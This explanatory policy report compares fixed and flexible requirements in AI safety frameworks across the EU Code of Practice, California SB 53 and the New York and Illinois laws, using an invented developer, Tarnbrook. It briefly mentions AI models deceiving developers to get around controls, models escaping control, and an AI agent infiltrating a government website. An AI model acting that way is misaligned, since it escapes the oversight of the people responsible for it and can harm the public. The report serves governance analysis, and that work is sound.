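# Minimum requirements and flexible implementation in tiered compliance for AI safety frameworks

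## Fixed requirements, flexible requirements and three kinds of tier

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Severe risks are those of large-scale harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build, or an AI system that people can no longer control. Developers give these documents names such as "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework". Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 now call for such frameworks too.

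Stelling and colleagues assess frameworks against an ideal with four parts. The developer identifies risks, decides how much risk it will accept, commits to safeguards, and names the people who make and check the decisions. The core is a set of if-then pairs. If tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, a certain safeguard must meet a certain standard. If the developer cannot make the safeguard meet that standard, it pauses development or release.

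A legislature, a standards body or a company's own board can prescribe each step engineers must take, or it can state the result it wants and let them choose the steps. It can also combine the two approaches and add tiers, such as heavier duties for bigger developers, scores for partial compliance, or ratings of how thoroughly an auditor checked. "Tiered compliance" can refer to any of these, so a claim about a "tier" is unclear until the speaker explains which kind they mean.

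### What it means to comply

"The company complies with its framework" can mean several things. The plainest meaning is that the company does what its own framework promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) uses "compliance" in this sense and warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies keep those promises. A lawyer may mean that the framework contains what a law or code demands. A member of the public may take it to mean that the framework is adequate to keep people safe. A developer that promises to "consider" testing each new model, considers it, and decides against it has complied in the first sense, whether or not its framework is adequate.

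ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The glossary doesn't define "conformity" alone or "compliance". It is therefore useful to ask of any claim of conformity or compliance which requirement it refers to, which object it covers (a model, a process or a whole company), and who demonstrated that the requirement was fulfilled.

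A conformity claim is a statement that a party, model or process meets a named standard or law. "Attestation" is narrower. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, which is the issuing of a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated. The statement is usually called a declaration when the company itself issues it and a certification when a third party does. "Compliant with the Code" on a company's website is a conformity claim even if no decision or demonstration supports it.

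Assessments also have fixed names that depend on who carries them out. In a self-assessment, the party making the claim checks it, while in a third-party assessment, a body independent of that party does. Hiring an outsider does not by itself make an assessment third-party, since ISO/IEC still class an audit as first-party when the consultant acts for the company and under its control. They class an assessment as second-party when it is done by a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the thing being checked.

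ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have already happened and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. The distinction matters for safety claims in particular, because "We tested the model in March" can be verified, but "Our safeguards will hold" can at most be validated, which confirms that the claim is plausible.

### Shall, should and may

Standards writers mark the force of a sentence with its verb. ISO/IEC (2021) set out the convention in their drafting rules, the Directives, Part 2:

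- "Shall" marks a requirement: objectively verifiable criteria from which a party cannot deviate if it wants to claim conformance.
- "Should" marks a recommendation: a course of action that the writers think particularly suitable, without ruling out others.
- "May" marks a permission.

Internet engineers use a similar convention. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, uses "must" and "shall" for absolute requirements and "may" for what is truly optional. Its "should" is stricter than the ISO/IEC one, which a firm can skip without a reason. A firm can depart from an RFC 2119 "should" for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after it has understood and weighed the full implications.

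"Must" can mislead anyone who moves between the two conventions. ISO/IEC use it only for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature, and not to create requirements. Bradner asks authors to include a sentence near the start that tells readers which definitions apply, and a safety framework would benefit from a similar sentence.

A standard imposes no obligation by itself, as ISO/IEC point out, but a law or contract that refers to it can. A company that writes "shall" in a voluntary framework can later change the wording. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific. They note that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible update or a retreat from the commitment.

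### One duty, written two ways

A fixed requirement is a duty that every covered party must meet in the stated way. A flexible requirement sets an aim that the covered party must meet but lets it choose the means. Both are written with "shall". A sentence with "should" is a recommendation, and under the ISO/IEC convention a party can ignore it and still claim conformance.

In ISO/IEC's example, specifying that a table "shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while specifying that it shall stay stable and intact under a stated test is a performance requirement. In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible because these leave room for better designs.

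For an AI case, take an invented developer, Tarnbrook, which is about to release a general-purpose model that is good at writing software. Tarnbrook owes one duty: test the model for dangerous cyber capability before release. A drafter could write that as a fixed requirement:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall run it on all 40 tasks of Cyber Test Set A, with ten attempts at each task, and record the score.

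Or as a flexible one:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall determine, by appropriate methods of its choice, whether the model has dangerous cyber capability.

Under the fixed wording, Tarnbrook knows exactly what it must do, and an inspector only needs to check whether the log contains 400 attempts. But the test can't change. Once models can solve all 40 tasks, or have seen them in training, the score is not very informative, but Tarnbrook must keep producing it. Under the flexible wording, Tarnbrook can use the best test available that month, but it could also ask the model three questions about hacking and call that method appropriate.

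*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes the same trade-off for AI regulation in general. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, where the right point can differ from one requirement to the next. Its sample principle, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, is much less specific than Tarnbrook's flexible wording because it does not mention a test.

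Even one sentence can be fixed in some respects and flexible in others. Both versions of Tarnbrook's duty fix the timing by requiring the test before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation organisation wrote from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer, also fixes the timing but lets the developer select or build the evaluations. The developer commits to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and to lighter tests at set points during development, including every doubling of effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods).

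An equivalence clause, which falls between a fixed and a flexible requirement, accepts another method if the party shows that it achieves the same result. In Tarnbrook's fixed wording it would read "or another test that the developer has shown to detect the same capabilities". The ISO/IEC drafting rules contain a similar clause for cases where the writers cannot state the performance they want and have to name a material. It allows the named material or any other that is proved equally suitable. Such a clause turns a fixed requirement into a flexible one with a default, and Tarnbrook can leave the default only if it already has evidence that the other test is equivalent.

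### Duty tiers, compliance levels and assurance levels

A duty tier is a class of developers or models that owes a given set of duties, usually defined by computing power, revenue or risk. METR's template includes a tier defined by risk, which covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own at no greater cost than hiring human experts. To make this measurable, the template sets the threshold at solving, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer must strengthen its protection against theft before it develops a model in this tier, and must check the identity of people who want the advanced cyber functions before it releases one to outsiders. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient for the risk. A duty tier determines only what a developer owes, so being in a high tier is not evidence that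 the developer has met its duties.

A compliance level is a grade, such as minimum or full, for how fully a party meets a standard. Stelling and colleagues produced something close to this when they scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores apply only to the documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its document.

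An assurance level measures how thoroughly someone has checked a claim, whatever its content. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level. A high level does not mean that the company complies, since an auditor with deep access can establish very reliably that it falls short. Independence does not guarantee a high level either, because a reviewer with no ties to the company may have read only its public documents.

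The first principle in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to writing standards that people can check against, is to separate three types of provision: requirements on the thing being assessed, methods for an individual check, and rules for the assessment as a whole. The second is to stay neutral about who does the checking. A drafter who follows both can later make audits stricter without changing the requirements.

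Tarnbrook could find itself in any of these positions:

| Tarnbrook's situation | Duty tier | Compliance level | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trains only small models and hires an independent auditor | Low: few duties | Full | High: the auditor saw internal records |
| It trains a large model and keeps the auditor | High: the cyber test and much else | Minimum | High: the auditor saw internal records |
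| It trains a large model and drops the auditor | High: the cyber test and much else | Full, by its own account | Low: nobody outside saw a test log |

In the last position, Tarnbrook can advertise "highest tier, full compliance". Readers could easily mistake "highest tier" for a safety grade, but it means only that the model is large. The result in the middle row looks worse in an advertisement but has much stronger evidence behind it.

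### Two ways for a scheme to fail

The fixed part of a framework can require too little to make a difference. Tarnbrook's fixed wording requires it to run a test and record the score, but not to act on the result. Tarnbrook could find that its model solves every task, record that score and release the model immediately without violating the requirement.

Real frameworks have gaps of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, and that seven scored zero on involving internal audit. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria are demanding for a young field because they draw on nuclear power and aviation. But the field's youth cannot explain all of the gap, since a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

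The flexible part can also be impossible to check. Most of the twelve companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be practical while the science is unsettled. They still conclude that the frameworks are better suited to internal learning than to accountability, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept a commitment.

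The ISO/IEC drafting rules address vague wording by allowing only requirements that someone can verify and banning phrases like "sufficiently strong". Following them would remove "appropriate" and "dangerous" from Tarnbrook's flexible wording, but it would also remove much else. On loss of control, for instance, Stelling and colleagues looked for safeguards and found that the companies mostly describe open research directions, which give a drafter little to verify. Deleting every duty that lacks a test will leave a scheme that anyone can check but that requires very little.

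## How current AI laws, codes and company frameworks divide the duties

The EU, California, New York and Illinois now have rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. None of these rules names a test that every developer must run or sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Legislators mostly set the procedure, specifying what a developer must write down, whom it must tell and by when. They left most of the substance to the developer, including the level of risk it will accept. A company that claims to comply with one of these laws may therefore be claiming something quite modest, and understanding that claim requires a close reading of the law.

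### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is, roughly, the company that places a model on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds in training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A model counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has more duties.

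Article 53 requires providers in both tiers to document the model for companies that build on it and for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

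Article 55 states aims and hardly any means, so its duties are about as flexible as a legal requirement can be. Codes of practice, for which Article 56 provides, are supposed to fill the gap. Independent experts whom the Commission appointed led the drafting of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs its Safety and Security chapter makes ten commitments:

1. Adopt a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date.
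2. Identify the systemic risks of each model.
3. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead.
5. Put safety mitigations in place.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised release.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market.
8. Assign responsibility for the risks within the company, with resources to match.
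9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary.

Many of the fixed parts are deadlines. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It must also review the framework at least once a year and report any incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days. The choice of risks is partly fixed too. Every signatory must look for other risks besides the four it has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

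The fourth commitment leaves the provider the most freedom, because the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and the Code mainly constrains their form. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, with at least one that none of the provider's models has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, in case its tests miss a capability or users get around its safeguards. These risk tiers are duty tiers that the provider sets for itself. When a model reaches one, the provider must apply the mitigations it listed for that tier. If the risks are still unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not proceed.

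If Tarnbrook signed the Code, it would have to assess cyber offence before release. It could set its threshold at a model that solves half of the attack tasks that take an expert eight hours, or at one that solves nearly all the tasks that take an expert a month. Both thresholds are measurable, but the second would allow the release of a far more dangerous model. The Code requires Tarnbrook to justify its choice but does not set a threshold.

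CSET is a little too optimistic that setting criteria in advance stops providers from loosening them when a release is near. A provider can update its framework, as long as it records what changed and why and sends the new version to the AI Office. The AI Office would see the change, but the public might not, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET itself criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny.

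Smaller firms can put less detail in their model reports, to the extent their size and capacity require, and can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a model after release. Under the Code's recitals, they should also have simplified ways of complying, including exemptions from some reporting. A small firm with a systemic-risk model still has to assess the risks. Separately, a provider is exempt from the sixth commitment, on security, for any model that is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. As freely available models improve, this exemption will cover more models without any amendment to the Code.

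Signing the Code is voluntary, and adhering to it does not prove compliance with the Act. The Code is worded as a guide for demonstrating compliance, and adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. In principle, the AI Office could find that a signatory had kept all ten commitments and still fallen short of Article 55. CSET describes a stronger effect, writing that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way. By July 2025 Meta had said that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

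The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a claim that an older model "complies with the AI Act" may refer to duties that are not yet due.

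The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. If the Commission doesn't, duties designed for a few leading companies will also apply to companies well behind the frontier.

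### California's SB 53

California took a lighter approach with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 (Tam, Baker McKenzie), after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed fixed requirements on developers, such as building a shutdown capability into their models. SB 53 instead sets requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

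The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law distinguishes "frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model, from "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

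Both classes must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, with basics such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Both must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute requires incident reporting from every frontier developer, though Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as a duty of large developers. Neither class may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

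Only large developers owe a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". They must write it, publish it, implement it and comply with it. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- national and international standards and industry best practices
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- mitigations
- the review of those mitigations before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
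- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries about internal use.

SB 53 thus specifies which topics a framework must cover but, as Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, not which standards or methods it has to use. Even the topic requirements are weaker than they seem, because the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. For example, the list includes third-party assessment, but the legislature removed a requirement for audits before it passed the bill. Read literally, this item allows a developer to write that it brings in outsiders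 when it sees a need.

The duty to comply with the framework makes a company's own commitments legally binding. Suppose Tarnbrook, a large frontier developer, promises in its framework to run 40 cyber tasks before every release. If it skips them, it breaks California law, even though the law doesn't specify those tasks. This approach suits a field where companies know more than the state, but it also gives Tarnbrook a reason to promise less. If it had written only that it "considers a range of evaluations as appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to show a breach. Stelling and colleagues found wording of this kind in most of the twelve frameworks they scored.

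Two provisions of SB 53 counter the incentive to be vague. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which gives outsiders some of the change history that Stelling and colleagues found missing. The state doesn't have to approve the change. Whether these provisions outweigh that incentive depends on how California applies the law. In November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing the state.

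The law is much more exact about harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
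- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This specifies which harms a developer's framework has to address, but not how likely such a harm must be before the developer has to withhold a model.

The compute threshold leaves gaps in coverage, as any such threshold would. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's latest models were not among them, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

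### New York and Illinois

New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same two classes of developer, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework topics as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful", and several of them take a decision away from the developer.

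A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. This wording is untested, but it gives the state a better argument against a two-sentence answer. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California lets a large developer choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, while New York has to agree to the schedule. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. That office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's fixed duties can grow without a new statute. New York's RAISE Act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

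Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act uses the same thresholds and topics, with California's softer verb, "approaches", and New York's 72-hour deadline. It also requires a yearly disclosure statement, and summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable. Its largest addition is a yearly independent audit, which no other US jurisdiction requires (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028.

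California and New York may accept a future federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois may accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act on the same condition, but only if the rule also requires comparable third-party audits.

Tarnbrook's position under these laws depends on two numbers:

| Tarnbrook's training compute and revenue | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
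|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $100 million | Upper tier | No duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million | Upper tier | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $600 million | Upper tier | All of the above, plus the framework and the other duties of large developers |

In the first row, Tarnbrook could truthfully say that it violates no state frontier AI law, because it has no duties under any of them. In the second row, its model is as large as the one in the third, but no state law requires it to write a framework for that model.

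The reporting duties are fixed but narrow. All three states define a critical safety incident as one involving death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In 2026 an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. An intrusion like that would fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt and there was no such deception, so the reporting deadline would not apply.

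Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, which includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The consensus doesn't extend to what a good framework contains.

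### A company framework without a law behind it

When a company adopts a framework voluntarily, it decides everything, including whether to keep a promise in the next version. For example, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause and separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Separating Anthropic's commitments from its recommendations for the industry helps readers check claims. The company can keep or break a commitment, but a recommendation is advice, which Anthropic doesn't break by failing to follow it alone. Anyone who quotes a recommendation as a promise by Anthropic is misreading the document. Drafters can use the same separation if each sentence makes clear whether it is a commitment or a recommendation.

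The laws mainly require documentation when a company removes a pause pledge. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that made such a change would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and would then be bound by the new version instead. A signatory of the EU's Code would have to record its reasons and inform the AI Office. It would also remain bound by the fourth commitment, which rules out going ahead while the risks are unacceptable. A weaker version of the pledge would therefore still apply under the Code, because the company would still decide what "unacceptable" means.

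### Two proposals from November 2026

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to new standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce them.

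There is no draft law yet. The government hasn't settled who counts as a frontier AI company, what a "serious risk" is or what counts as "rapidly", so it isn't yet clear how the plan divides decisions between the state and the developer. The duty to allow independent evaluation would go beyond SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment.

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of the US Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Under that framework, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models, and only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would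 cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which the state laws would treat as a smaller developer.

Most of the bill's duties look familiar. Developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would also review each developer regularly. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

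Its provision for stopping a model has no equivalent in the three state laws. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that foreseeably threatened near-term harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

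### Fixed procedure and self-chosen risk

The table below shows how the regimes and proposals divide the decisions. The Code's requirements, in the first row, bind only companies that sign it.

| Regime | Who is covered | Fixed | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with most safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | Four risks to assess; framework and model report before release; incident deadlines; no going ahead with unacceptable risk | Choice of tests and mitigations; what counts as acceptable |
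| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | Ten framework topics; publication; compliance with own framework; incident reports in 15 days | Content of the framework, including thresholds and any promise to stop |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | The same topics "in detail"; incident reports in 72 hours; filing with the state | As in California, but the state can add reporting rules |
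| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | As in California | The same topics; incident reports in 72 hours; yearly filing and audit | As in California |
| Company framework alone | The company itself | Nothing from outside | Everything, including later changes |
| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies, so far undefined | Six duties, without details | Not yet settled |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Very large models, plus a revenue or research-spending test | Testing, publication, incident reports, outside review; a court can halt a model above a stated level of harm | Apparently, how much risk to accept below that level |

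These texts generally fix procedure and leave acceptable risk to the developer, but there are exceptions to both. Some procedures are flexible: a large developer in California updates its framework "as appropriate" after each yearly review, and a signatory of the EU's Code chooses when during development to run lighter tests. Drafters tended to fix duties that an official can check against a date, such as publishing, filing and notifying. They left developers discretion over duties that require technical judgement, even when those duties were procedural.

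A larger difference is that the EU and the US states leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer in different senses. Suppose Tarnbrook's model crosses the company's own threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and its safeguards then fail their tests. If Tarnbrook has signed the EU's Code and the risk is unacceptable under its own criteria, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The AI Office can also question whether the criteria were good enough, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks whatever they have promised in their frameworks.

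In California, the answer depends on what Tarnbrook wrote in its framework. If it committed to holding back such a model, releasing it would be unlawful. If it committed only to having senior managers review the results, they can review them, approve the release and publish a summary of the assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it weighs the adequacy of its mitigations before deployment, but it doesn't require the mitigations to be adequate. New York's and Illinois' laws work the same way, and an Illinois auditor would check Tarnbrook against those requirements.

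There is a reasonable case for leaving the level open. The methods for measuring these risks are still changing, as the Code acknowledges, and a legislature that set a number in law today could easily pick one that nobody knows how to measure. CSET's counterargument is that companies without predefined thresholds decide how much risk to impose on society when they most want to release a product. The EU responds by requiring companies to commit to a measurable threshold early, which helps with the timing but doesn't stop them from choosing a threshold that is too lax.

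Anthropic's draft bill is the only text here that would set a threshold of harm in the law itself, and that threshold is very high. Baker Botts observes that no incident recently disclosed by a leading laboratory has caused damage over $1 billion or widespread deaths. A court could act on a foreseeable risk before any harm occurred, but the Department of Commerce would first have to convince a judge that a disaster on that scale was near.

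## Deciding which requirements to fix and which to leave open

Legislators may have been right to fix deadlines and leave technical judgements to developers, but a drafter still needs a reason for each choice. Schuett and colleagues propose a method for finding one, which they apply to one requirement at a time. Their "rule" is close to a fixed requirement, and their "principle" is the most abstract kind of flexible requirement.

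### Two questions for each requirement

The drafter first asks how specific the requirement can be at most. The answer is a ceiling, and it depends on four things:

- How well do people understand the risk? If nobody can describe the chain of events that leads to harm, a detailed rule may miss the danger or burden firms for nothing.
- Is it clear which behaviour reduces the risk? It helps if best practices exist and work in much the same way for every firm.
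- How important is legal certainty? The more firms need to know in advance whether they comply, the stronger the case for detail.
- Do the firms' interests match the aim of the requirement? If they do, a regulator can let firms interpret it. If they don't, the regulator should either prescribe the behaviour or watch closely how firms interpret the aim.

The drafter then asks whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail. The best choice is whoever knows enough, can update the text quickly enough and has interests close to the public's. A legislature might hesitate to delegate to an industry-dominated standards body, for example. It also matters whether the delegating body can supervise the work and take it back. Detail normally increases from legislature to regulator to standards body, so a law can stay broad while a standard under it is precise.

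The right level of detail can change over time. US nuclear regulators started with specific requirements and began moving towards broader ones in the 1990s, after the specific ones had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move in the opposite direction. They point out that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators began with less.

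### Where Schuett and colleagues place AI safety practices

Schuett and colleagues try the method on nine practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They call the method coarse and say they are quite unsure about the exact positions. Five of the nine come out as abstract.

One proposal would have the law require developers to have a safety framework and describe its purpose and main parts, but leave out the capability thresholds, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. It would also state the requirement to prevent misuse in general terms. For several years, developers relied heavily on human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Later research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may work better. A rule that named the first technique would have held developers to it.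 A standards body could instead set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

Labelling requirements for AI-generated content are placed towards the specific end because standards for tracing the origin of digital content already exist. This placement seems too confident because, as its proponents acknowledge, watermarks don't consistently survive tampering. A detailed rule could therefore oblige every developer to use a label that a forger can remove.

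The duty to let outsiders report vulnerabilities can be fairly specific for ordinary software bugs, but should be left more open for flaws in the model itself. Companies have long experience with reward programmes for people who find software bugs. These programmes protect finders from legal threats, state what they pay, and let finders publish a bug after a set number of days, which pushes the company to repair it. A flaw in the model, such as a tendency to leak training data, may have no known repair, so a publication deadline could help attackers more than it helps the developer. When part of a duty can be fixed and part should stay open, the drafter should probably write it as two separate duties.

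### The arguments for fixing more

A developer knows in advance whether it complies with a specific rule, and an inspector can check compliance with little effort, as with the fixed version of Tarnbrook's cyber test. Principles also give officials more discretion, which they can use arbitrarily, so a developer may prefer a strict rule to a vague one.

Competition is another reason to fix more requirements, because a fixed minimum removes the reward for doing less than it requires. Suppose Tarnbrook and a rival both have to test their models "appropriately". Tarnbrook spends six weeks on its tests and the rival two days. Unless a regulator objects, the rival releases first, and Tarnbrook has a reason to test less next time. Both companies would drift towards the weakest reading of "appropriately" that a regulator tolerates.

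Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but real security requires enforceable standards and independent oversight. Governor Newsom's administration reached a similar view in November 2026. It recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A baseline set by the state can still be broad, so the state would also have to decide how much detail to include.

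### The arguments for leaving more open

Rules about a new technology go out of date, and legislatures are slow to amend them. Developers also know things that officials don't, such as which techniques bring out the full abilities of their own models. If a rule prescribes one safety method, a developer gains little by inventing a better one. A developer can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emission limits in the official test but not on the road.

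Google made some of these arguments in October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It opposed both having many tiers of duties and defining tiers by training compute. It argued that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in risk if only one developer has tested its model carefully. Google wanted the law to set the objective of addressing new risks from new capabilities, and to leave the tests, thresholds and safeguards to voluntary codes. It added that if legislators had written specific tools for measuring capabilities into the rules earlier, those tools would already have been outdated.

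Google's criticism of compute thresholds was sound, but its alternative wasn't ready. It wanted to sort models by their performance in tests, which it compared to car crash tests, but it conceded that these were still "very nascent". A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can calculate it. The paper also shows how an argument for flexibility can serve the company that makes it. Google called universal external testing disproportionate, and it preferred to disclose its methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) rather than the results. The EU eventually adopted both the compute threshold Google had opposed and the kind of voluntary code it had requested.

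Most of these arguments concern technical methods and are much weaker when applied to reporting duties. A deadline for reporting an accident doesn't become obsolete when models improve, and a developer's superior knowledge is a reason to require it to report.

### Trust but verify

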